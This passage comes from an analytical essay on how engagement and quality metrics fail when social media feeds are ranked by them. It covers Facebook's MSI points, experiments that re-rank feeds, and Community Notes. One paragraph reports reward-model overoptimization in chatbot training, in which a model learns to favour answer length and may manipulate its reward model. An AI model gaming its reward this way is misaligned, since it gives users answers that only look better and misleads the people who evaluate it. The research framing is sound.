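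*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation of leaked internal documents, found that Facebook had a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and the company feared that users might eventually leave.

Facebook measured success with a points system for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook had little more than a month to decide on the weights, according to an internal note quoted in a CNN report published by KEYT. Staff surveyed tens of thousands of users and studied usage data. A spokeswoman told CNN that a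 good deal of research had gone into MSI and that Facebook had tested several versions before the launch.

The reported weights depended on the kind of interaction and the relationship between the people, not on whether people were pleasant to each other. In autumn 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post, a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had received 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments earned the post as many points as 480,000 likes, before multipliers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year.

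Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80 percent negative. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed that they tried to avoid such attacks, but that "you use what works". Similar complaints came from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had even shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

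Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices, and wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. But users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful, and tests that August showed the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day.

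One of several fixes the researchers proposed was to remove "downstream MSI", a boost for posts likely to attract comments or further shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests suggested that this reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for civic and health information in spring 2020. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan, describes a one-month test in countries at risk of violence, comparing the removal of the downstream-share term with limits on how fast and how far reshares could travel. But when staff asked to extend the downstream change to other subjects, Zuckerberg resisted. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was therefore judging a correction to MSI by its effect on MSI, the measure the researchers had found to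 be misleading.

Facebook rejected this account. A spokesperson told Fox Business, in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that research showed that meaningful engagement with friends and family is better for well-being than the alternative. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotes and argued that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so rejecting one doesn't mean that the company ignores its research. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimization to some extent and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

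Backstrom's answer is close to Goodhart's law, and the company's point about long-term trends is fair, but neither addresses the narrower charge that the change rewarded nastier posts. The evidence for that charge is good but not conclusive. Several political parties in different countries gave the researchers similar accounts, and some admitted to behaviour that reflected badly on them, but politicians also have reason to blame an algorithm for their own choices. Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43 percent increase in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but it covers 15 months that began with the clashes over Catalan independence, so it is weak evidence about Facebook's ranking. Nieman Lab reported that divisive topics and "angry" reactions dominated about 14 months after the change, but cautioned that such content might have risen anyway. The leaked papers listed by Gizmodo include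 a survey of a 2018 "ranking holdout". If that was a random group of users who kept the old ranking, comparing them with everyone else would provide much better evidence than the parties' complaints.

Some coverage made the weights look worse than they were. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized a Washington Post headline about "five points for anger", because the love, laughter, surprise and sadness reactions got the same extra weight. As *How Facebook Fills the Feed* recounts, Facebook later reduced the weights for emoji and cut the one for "angry" to zero. In August 2021 it announced tests that would give less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. By June 2026, Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* listed many predictions, such as whether someone will scroll past a post or how long they will stay on a linked site. Most of these still predict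 what people will do rather than whether they will be glad they did it.

The case involves at least two of the four mechanisms. Comments may well be a sign of meaningful exchange among friends, but Facebook increased them partly by promoting posts that strangers fought over, which is causal Goodhart. The parties then changed what they posted, which is adversarial Goodhart. The measure was also weak from the start because it didn't distinguish a conversation from a quarrel, so Goodhart's law doesn't explain the whole problem.

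### Experiments with proxies under pressure

Researchers can study the same problem under controlled conditions by keeping a second measure that nobody optimizes. An early example comes from chatbot training. Developers often train a chatbot to get high scores from a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a separate "gold" model to stand in for people's real preferences. As training continued, scores from the reward model could keep rising while scores from the gold model fell.

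The paper gives answer length as an example of how this might happen. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model that learns to favour length will then encourage longer answers that are no more informative. The researchers didn't expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They warned that their results might not hold for stronger models, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much the models of 2026 might manipulate a reward model.

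*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites later research on two usual precautions, stopping the training early and penalizing a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. In one of the cited papers, Kwa and colleagues (2024) found that the penalty can fail to prevent severe problems when the reward model's errors have heavy tails, the same condition that El-Mhamdi and Hoang identified.

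CHASE is closer to a feed, because the ranking stays fixed and the writers adapt to it. It simulates this with documents from six areas, including news, debate and retail. For each of 20 queries per area, one language model ranks between 5 and 10 documents. Software then compares the top 10 percent with the rest on 25 features, such as word count, readability and density of citations, and picks the five that best predict a high ranking. A second language model rewrites some of the losing documents, about 29 percent per round on average, to bring them closer to the winners on those five features. The process runs for 20 rounds. A third model, from a different company, rates the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

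Gao and colleagues measured the rank correlation between closeness to the winners' profile and these quality ratings. The correlation fell in all six areas, by 0.068 on average. In news it dropped from 0.164 to 0.060, and in debate from 0.104 to 0.039. The documents' average quality didn't generally fall: it hardly changed in several areas and rose in retail. Imitating the winners therefore became a less reliable guide to quality without doing quality much harm, which is nearer to the weak version of the law than to the strong one.

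To check that rewriting alone wasn't responsible, the researchers ran the simulation again with randomly chosen targets:

| Area | Change in correlation, winners' features | Change in correlation, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

This supports their explanation, though the debate result is weaker than it looks. The debate's random version began with a correlation of only 0.009, so there was hardly any relationship to lose. All the correlations were small even before anyone adapted, so the features of winning documents were never a good sign of quality. The simulated writers also had unusually clean information about what wins and didn't try to outguess each other. CHASE shows that a ranking can lose some of its value even if the ranker doesn't change and no one means to be dishonest, but not how quickly this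 would happen among real people arguing on a forum.

### Showing people their scores

In these experiments, users don't see the score. A platform could also display it, the way platforms already display likes, in the hope that people will behave better when they can see what counts as good.

In *Beyond Likes*, Wu and Zhao (2025) built a language-model scorer that gives comments a prosocial score from 0 to 10, based on principles from positive psychology such as expressing gratitude or supporting relationships. When participants chose between comments and saw only popularity scores, they picked the more prosocial comment 50.9 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent when they also saw the prosocial score. People evidently pay attention to such a score even when it appears next to a familiar popularity score.

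But the experiment used the prosocial score both as the treatment and as the standard of success. The result shows that people follow a score they are shown, not that they would have judged the chosen comments to be better without it. A flawed score might have influenced their choices just as much. Participants also chose among existing comments and couldn't write their own to score well, so the experiment didn't test adversarial Goodhart, in which people game the measure.

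People talk for many reasons, including to inform, to understand, to comfort and to find out whether they are wrong. In his account of Twitter as a game, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that likes and retweets give speakers a simple, immediate and public count of success, and that some begin to pursue the count instead. He calls this "value capture". In Goodhart's law, the people running a forum still want good conversation but have a bad measure of it. Value capture goes further, because the speakers stop wanting what the measure was supposed to represent.

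Nguyen doesn't object to the simple goals that games need to be fun, because players can put them aside when the game ends, but conversation has no such ending. Likes also record an immediate reaction, so a remark that irritates someone today and changes their mind next year gets no like from them. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, too lists gamification among the features of online life that may change speakers' incentives to be truthful.

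One reply is that platforms count the wrong things and should count better ones. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "discourse score" and badges that could reward credible sources, constructive argument, engagement with opponents and publicly changing one's mind. But a person who collects badges for changing their mind may come to care about being seen to change it, which is Nguyen's worry. The white paper also proposes the opposite remedy, a feed that hides counts of likes, shares and followers. The proposals are meant as alternatives, and a platform could compare them by randomly assigning some communities to each. It would have to ask members what they want from a discussion, before and after the test, because their scores couldn't show whether their reasons for talking had changed.

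### Matching safeguards to failures

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) reviews ways to make measures harder to distort and the drawbacks of each. None works against all four mechanisms.

Against regressional error, the obvious defence is to combine several measures. Suppose the forum averages two scores that each correlate at 0.48 with quality and make unrelated errors. The correlation of the average is

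0.48 / √(0.48² + (1 − 0.48²)/2) = 0.61

and, if nobody games the scores, the quality of the top 1 percent rises from 1.28 to 1.63. If stock phrases add 3 to one score and nothing to the other, their advantage shrinks from 3 standard deviations to 1.9. But if both scores give credit for "I understand", the second is almost no protection. Manheim makes the same point about schools, where testing more subjects doesn't help if pupils cheat on all the tests. He also warns that anything left out of a measure implicitly counts for nothing. A feed that scores only civility and receptiveness gives people no reason to be accurate.

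A cap limits extremal failures. Instead of always preferring the highest score, the forum could choose at random among all posts that score above 1 standard deviation. In the worked example, this would cut the phrase-adders' share of the chosen posts from 99 to 24 percent. Average quality would also fall, from 0.68 to 0.56, because the forum would no longer favour excellent posts over decent ones. A cap raises average quality when a few people have a very large advantage. If only 1 percent of writers added phrases, and the phrases guaranteed them the top places, maximizing the score would give an average quality of 0, no better than picking posts at random, while the cap would give 0.69. People may also aim for the cap itself, as airlines did when a limit on crews' working hours became a target.

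To check for causal failures, a platform needs an outcome that its ranking software never uses. Before giving a score more weight, the platform can raise that score for a random group of users and ask them, in a separate survey, whether they trust or understand each other any better. A permanent holdout group would show whether the benefit lasts. The survey stops being an independent check if the ranking software optimizes predicted answers to it. Facebook's surveys detected a problem in the first summer, but the company had no rule that a bad result on the independent measure could overturn a good result on MSI.

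A measure is harder to game if it is secret, if its weights are partly random, or if the forum chooses the exact formula only after people have posted. Secrecy alone is weak protection because people can learn from what succeeds. The simulated writers in CHASE never saw the ranker's instructions and worked from the features of the winners, and Spanish parties learned what worked on Facebook by watching their own engagement. Changing the measure regularly makes these lessons outdated sooner. However, people can reasonably object that it is unfair to lose their audience under a rule they couldn't know. Manheim suggests announcing the possible components in advance and letting an uninvolved third party decide afterwards which ones to count. A target that requires approval from opposing groups might be harder to fake, though groups can manipulate those ratings too.

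Human audits can catch any of these failures if the auditors read the posts that the feed promotes most. In the worked example with a gain of 3, a random sample of 50 posts would contain two or three with added phrases, and a reader might well dismiss them. In a sample of 50 from the top 1 percent, nearly all would have them. Auditors should also judge the posts without seeing their scores. Before launch, a forum can ask people to try to get the worst post they can think of to the top of the feed, a rehearsal that Manheim calls "pre-gaming". If they succeed within an afternoon, the forum would do better to keep the score for its monthly report and rank posts some other way.

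## What happened when social media feeds were re-ranked by these measures?

For years, only the platforms could run randomized experiments on real feeds. Meta ran several with academics around the 2020 US election. One, by Nyhan and colleagues, studied like-minded sources, another gave people a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, and a third disabled reshares. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three had null effects on polarization and other political attitudes. It also cites research by Gauthier and colleagues, who switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no change in affective polarization.

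These experiments limited or switched off existing platform features. None ranked posts by civility or openness, so they don't show whether a feed built on such a measure would help.

### Changing a feed without the platform's help

Researchers can now test their own rankings with a browser extension that participants install. When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests a batch of posts from X's server, and the extension intercepts the data before the posts are displayed. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to the method, explains that the extension can then reorder the posts, insert others, rewrite their text or change the like counts shown.

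Stray and colleagues used an extension that worked in four steps:

1. It collected the first posts in the feed, usually up to 50, and sent their text to the researchers' server.
2. Classifiers on the server scored each post.
3. The server reordered, removed or added posts, but left advertisements and posts without text where they were.
4. It returned the new list after half a second, and the page displayed the posts as usual.

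The control group's posts went through the same extra step as the re-ranked posts but kept their original order, because the delay alone might have changed people's behaviour.

The method has two main limits. An extension can only rearrange what the platform has already selected, unless the researchers find extra posts elsewhere. It also can't alter the apps on people's phones, where most social media use happens.

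### Hiding toxic posts

The simplest intervention is to remove whatever a classifier rates as toxic. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 742 people. For a random group of them, the researchers hid all text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify. Over six weeks, this removed 7 percent of the posts, comments and replies in that group's browsers and lowered the average toxicity of what they saw by 73 percent.

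People with the cleaner feeds spent 1.3 minutes less per day on Facebook, a drop of 9 percent, and saw 27 percent fewer advertisements there and 6 percent fewer on Twitter. They spent 1.8 minutes more per day on other sites, mostly other social media. If only one platform cleaned up its feed, it would therefore lose some business to its rivals.

Their own posts and comments became 30 percent less toxic on Facebook and 25 percent less on Twitter. The researchers take this as evidence that toxicity is contagious. People may also have had fewer insults to reply to, which would make their writing less toxic even if they were as quick to anger as before.

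Less engagement doesn't necessarily mean that people were worse off, because they may click on toxic posts out of curiosity and regret it. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to open the comments. But there was some evidence that they would want more money to read hateful posts again than similar neutral ones.

A later experiment found that hiding toxic posts made people feel worse. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit and, for some of them, hid posts that Perspective scored above 0.33. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse among people with filtered feeds than among the others, and the share with at least moderate symptoms was 12 percentage points higher.

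The researchers also hid the same proportion of posts at random from another group, whose mental health didn't change, so missing posts alone don't explain the harm. Loneliness is a more likely explanation, because hiding a friend's angry posts also hides news from that friend. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the harm to mental health was greater for people who got more of their feed from peers than from large accounts.

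The results are compatible with an effect of anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations. Hiding toxic posts may also be worse for well-being than demoting them, since Stray and colleagues found no change in well-being when they moved toxic posts further down the feed. The researchers don't conclude that toxicity is harmless, and they cite evidence that hateful posts contribute to violence offline. But a platform can't assume that its users are better off when its toxicity score falls.

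### Fewer and more hostile posts on X

Posts can increase hostility between parties without being rude, so Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues looked for posts that expressed particular political attitudes in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), lists eight of these attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A language model counted how many of the eight each political post expressed, and the researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

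The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. After three days with ordinary feeds, some had hostile posts pushed far down their feeds for a week. Others had hostile posts from other participants' feeds added to theirs. The table shows how each group differed from its own control group.

| | Hostile posts demoted | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
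| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The two experiments support each other, since changing exposure in opposite directions moved people's feelings in opposite directions. Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74 percent reported no effect on their experience of X. Time spent, likes and reposts did not measurably change. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

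The estimates are imprecise, however. The true gain in warmth from demoting hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. It is also unclear why the two effects were similar in size. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 11 percent of them hostile, so demotion removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day, while the other treatment added only about 4. Perhaps unfamiliar hostile posts influence people more than the ones they are used to, or perhaps the similarity is a coincidence.

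A ranking like this also involves political judgement. Opposing a bipartisan deal is an ordinary position in a democracy, but it counts toward a post's demotion. The post would need to express three other attitudes from the list to be demoted.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The most ambitious of these experiments compared five ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, they tested the algorithms on 9,386 Americans who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. Participants got either a feed ranked by one of the five algorithms or an unchanged feed, and answered surveys when they joined, just before the presidential election and just before the inauguration.

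In the table, an asterisk marks changes that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. A negative figure is an improvement for polarization, but for experience it means that people's experience of the platforms got worse.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved posts and comments with constructive qualities up | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
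| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, with a penalty for toxic or inflammatory qualities | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
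| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15 percent of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

The first two rankers used Perspective's bridging attributes. Uprank Bridging ordered posts by B, the average of their scores for reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The version with a penalty used

B − ½P − ½T

where T averages four scores for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. P does the same for manipulative rhetoric, such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage.

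Suppose a baker calmly explains how closing the high street would affect deliveries, and a wheelchair user writes a well-argued but furious post about being ignored by the council. These invented scores show how the penalty could reverse their order:

| Post | B | P | T | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Wheelchair user | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

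In the experiment, the version with the penalty reduced polarization significantly and the version without it didn't. But the difference between the two results is only 0.027 standard deviations, and its standard error is at least 0.02 by a rough calculation, so it falls short of the usual threshold for significance, which is about twice the standard error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a feed must demote bad posts as well as promote good ones. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't distinguish the two rankers.

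The researchers also had to correct the measure before using it. They dropped Perspective's "nuance" score because it mostly reflected the length of a comment. The nuance classifier had scored 0.88 on its test data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the high score didn't show how poorly the classifier separated nuance from length. Jigsaw, which built the classifiers, partly funded these two arms of the experiment, and some of its staff are co-authors of the paper.

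### What changed and what didn't

The researchers had planned to judge success mainly by pooling all five rankers. These are the pooled results for the main surveys:

| Outcome | Change (SD) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 | 0.012 |
| Experience on the platforms | −0.038 | 0.012 |
| Empathy for the other party | +0.012 | 0.028 |
| Well-being | −0.003 | 0.019 |
| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 | 0.018 |
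| Belief that the other party supports violence | +0.018 | 0.027 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | 0.046 |
| Trust in people generally | +0.062 | 0.029 |

The original plan had ten main outcomes. The researchers merged two about experiences on the platforms, measured platform use separately, and asked about negative emotions only within the feed, where they found no effect. Trust was a secondary outcome.

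The index of polarization combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the rankers narrowed the average gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees, from about 40 to 38.5. Stray and colleagues compare this to undoing two and a half years of rising polarization, since the American gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, but that comparison makes the change sound bigger than it is. The thermometer result has a standard error of 0.79 degrees, so it isn't significant by itself at the 5 percent level.

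Ratings of the other party rose by 0.025 standard deviations and ratings of people's own party fell by 0.028, though neither change is significant separately. About half of the improvement may therefore have come from people liking their own party less, rather than from warmer feelings toward opponents. This measure would also record an improvement if someone became equally disgusted with both parties.

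Stray and colleagues mention no correction for testing ten outcomes, although one or two could easily look significant by chance. The strictest common correction would divide the usual threshold by ten, to 0.005. The polarization result, with a p-value of about 0.02, would fail, while the worsening of people's experience, at about 0.002, would pass. This correction is arguably too severe, because reducing polarization was the main purpose of four of the five rankers. Even so, the evidence that the rankers made social media slightly less pleasant is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization.

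The questions about experience asked whether people had learned something useful, had a meaningful connection, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. These rankers inserted posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow, and some of the news was probably depressing.

More surprisingly, Add News didn't improve people's knowledge of the news. Participants judged whether each of five recent headlines was true or false, and this test may have been too short to detect a small gain. But people with the extra news scored, if anything, slightly lower. So far there is no evidence that any of the five rankers moved people closer to a shared reality.

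The increase in trust also needs checking. The survey's scale ran from 0 (most people can be trusted) to 100 (you can't be too careful), so a higher number indicates more trust only if the researchers reversed the scale before the analysis. The supplement doesn't mention that they did.

The paper's subtitle describes reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", and its abstract reports that the rankers increased time on X by 0.32 minutes a day and reduced it by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. These figures are supposed to cover all five rankers, but they nearly match the paper's results for the two Perspective rankers alone. A likely reason is that the statistical model compares people at the same point after their start date, and the control group's start date matches only the two rankers that began first. A simple average of the five rankers' separate results gives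 an increase of 0.13 minutes on X and decreases of 0.29 on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit.

Although these changes were only seconds a day, some rankers increased time on X, so platforms' existing algorithms don't necessarily maximize time spent. Nobody knows why X differed from the other platforms. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X before the experiment, the main result, a fall in polarization, was only 0.015 standard deviations and no longer significant. The rankers may work mainly on X, or the remaining sample may have been too small to detect the effect.

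Stray and colleagues see their result as consistent with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found and the 0.96 degrees in Levy's Facebook experiment. All three effects are in the same direction, which is encouraging, but Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth toward the other party, whereas the others measured the gap between the two parties. The null results from Meta's experiments don't contradict these findings. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* points out that Meta tested different changes, and an effect of 0.027 standard deviations is well within the range that Nyhan and colleagues couldn't rule out.

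### Turning down the loudest accounts

A platform could also limit the accounts that dominate the feed and leave individual posts alone. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment by William Brady and colleagues on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each got one of three feeds at random. One promoted posts likely to get engagement, and one showed the newest posts first. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post constantly.

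Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed contained about 37 percent more moral outrage before the election and nearly 80 percent more afterwards. Its users also came to think that people in their network disliked the other party more. They didn't become more likely to post or share moral outrage.

After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based one. The diversified feed also gave them a more accurate idea of what others considered acceptable to post. But it did not significantly reduce animosity, according to a summary of the paper *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*.

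The same summary suggests that the content improved only modestly. Brady and colleagues counted posts that were moralized, emotional or about political groups. After the election, the engagement-based feed had 23 percent more of this content than the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The diversified feed had 6 to 7 percent less than the engagement-based feed. This implies that it still had about 15 percent more than the chronological feed, which did better by this measure.

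It's unclear how much of the reduction in toxicity came from quieting extreme accounts. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that the new algorithm made no decisions about content. But Northwestern University's account says the design made toxic posts less likely to appear, and the summary mentions a toxicity filter and the use of Perspective to measure toxicity. If Perspective scores helped select the posts, a lower Perspective score for the feed is partly a result of the design, and only the survey answers provide an independent test.

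### Would a full rollout do more?

Stray and colleagues give three reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted these rankings for everyone:

- The extension changed only desktop feeds, and a platform could change its mobile apps too.
- People who become less polarized also like and share less polarizing posts, so the benefit could spread to their contacts.
- Politicians, journalists and other prolific posters would have a reason to write more constructively if that won them a larger audience.

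The researchers add that a platform could keep a ranking running indefinitely. One-off interventions, such as a short conversation with an opponent, reduce the party gap by 5.4 degrees on average, but the effects tend to fade. The final survey in the Challenge came three to four months after the new rankings began, which the researchers consider long enough for people to get used to the change.

The argument about phones is convincing, at least for the direction of the effect. The evidence that toxicity spreads is mixed. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid other people's toxic posts from participants' feeds, the participants' own posts became less toxic, but the feeds on Bluesky didn't change what users posted.

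The third argument could easily support the opposite conclusion. A politician with a million followers might have had only a handful in the experiment, and so had no reason to write differently. If a whole platform used the formula, the politician would have a reason to become more constructive, but also a reason to add a personal story and a few respectful phrases to the same attack. The experiments measured neither response, so they can't show whether the rankings would still work under adversarial Goodhart. They also can't show what would happen if the platform's own engineers spent years optimizing the score.

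Even a larger fall in polarization might not make democracy healthier. Many scholars worry that dislike of the other party weakens support for democratic rules and can lead to violence, but Stray and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that other researchers, including Broockman and Kalla, find limited evidence of this. The Challenge reduced polarization too little to settle the dispute, and it didn't measurably change empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence.

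The researchers say they want to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it. The feeling thermometer doesn't show whether they have succeeded, because people might feel a degree warmer toward their opponents after reading a good argument from the other side, or after seeing fewer reasons to be angry about anything.

### MySky, a feed that people can choose

After the experiment, members of the team began work on GreenEarth, a project to build open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), a sympathetic newsletter article, reports that more than 60,000 people were using MySky, a feed that builds on the Challenge, by the end of August 2026.

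MySky gathers posts from accounts a person follows, posts those accounts have liked, posts about topics the person has engaged with before, and popular posts from elsewhere on Bluesky. It gives each post one score for how engaging it is likely to be and another for how constructive it seems. The second score rises with qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and compassion, and falls with scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity. Users move sliders to set how much each score counts, and they can ask why a post appeared.

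The sliders address the objection that a company shouldn't decide for everyone what good conversation is. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also treats ranking as a question of values. But MySky users can choose only how much weight to give its definition of "constructive", so someone who thinks moral outrage is sometimes the right response may not find a setting that suits them. People who seek out a constructive feed may also need it less than people who don't.

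The constructiveness score builds on classifiers from Perspective. If MySky still depends on them when Jigsaw closes Perspective, MySky's developers will have to replace the score and check that the new one measures the same qualities.

The newsletter article reports how many people use MySky but not whether it does them any good. The developers could find out by randomly setting the constructiveness slider higher for some new users than for others, leaving everyone free to move it, and asking them a few months later how they feel about their opponents, what they know about the news and whether they are lonely. They wouldn't need to recruit anyone through market research firms or ask people to install an extension.

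## Is approval from opposing groups a safer target?

Most of the re-ranked feeds relied on software that scores a post by its text, and writers can learn which wording scores well. The alternative is to look at who approves of a post, whatever its wording. A feed could promote a post about the high street if both supporters and opponents of the closure like it, and hold back one that pleases one side and angers the other. Someone who added "I understand" to an attack would still need approval from the people being attacked.

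Aviv Ovadya proposed this approach in the Belfer Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022), as a way to stop engagement-based feeds from driving people apart without increasing censorship. Ovadya and Luke Thorburn later widened the idea in *Bridging Systems* (2023) to anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides, including group deliberation with human facilitators. A common version rewards "diverse approval", which means approval from people who usually disagree. (The ranker of that name that Stray and colleagues tested relied on a language model's guesses, not on real people's reactions.)

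### How Community Notes finds agreement

The best-known bridging system is X's Community Notes, which Twitter launched as Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If a note passes, everyone sees it under the post. An early rule required 84 percent of a note's ratings to be "helpful", which a like-minded group could achieve by voting together.

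Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the formula that replaced this rule. It predicts the rating that person u will give note n, where 1 is helpful and 0 is not:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful.
- iᵤ is how lenient this rater is.
- iₙ is how helpful the note is, after allowing for everything else in the formula.
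- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single axis. If they are on the same side, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If they are on opposite sides, it goes down.

The software has no information about what the axis means or which party anyone supports. It searches for the values that best reproduce the ratings, so people who usually rate alike end up close together. A note appears if its own term, iₙ, is at least 0.40. It counts as not helpful at −0.08 or below, and needs more ratings if iₙ is between those values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by June 2025, a note's position on the axis also had to be between −0.5 and 0.5 for it to appear.

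Suppose someone posts that closing the high street would block ambulances. One note on the post reads, "Another lie from the car lobby." A second links to the council's plan, which lets emergency vehicles through. Each note gets ten ratings, nine of them "helpful", so both would have passed the 84 percent rule. But nine supporters of the closure and one opponent rate the first note, while five people from each side rate the second.

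To keep the sums short, put all supporters at +1 and all opponents at −1, treat them as equally lenient, and set μ at 0.17, the value that Truong and colleagues took from X's full data. For the insult, the formula then has to satisfy

0.17 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 (supporters)

0.17 + iₙ − fₙ = 0 (opponents)

Adding the two equations shows that iₙ is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus 0.17.

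| Note | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Note's own term | Note's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | Not shown |
| Link to the plan | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.73 | 0.1 | Shown |

Another 900 approving supporters wouldn't raise the insult's score, because their average is already 1. But a note doesn't need majority approval from both sides. If every supporter approves, approval from 20 percent of opponents is enough in this simplified version, so "approved by both sides" somewhat overstates the requirement.

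The example leaves out a penalty on large values, which the software makes five times heavier on iₙ than on the positions. The penalty matters when, for instance, ten supporters approve of a note and no opponent has rated it, because no one can tell from the ratings whether the note is good or merely partisan. In this case the software would set iₙ at about 0.14 and the note's position at about 0.69, so the note would have to wait for approval from the other side. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on iₙ because they preferred missing good notes to showing bad ones.

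After a first calculation, the software also removes raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66 percent of the time, and people who wrote too many poor notes. It then repeats the calculation. In the early data, these filters removed about half of the raters.

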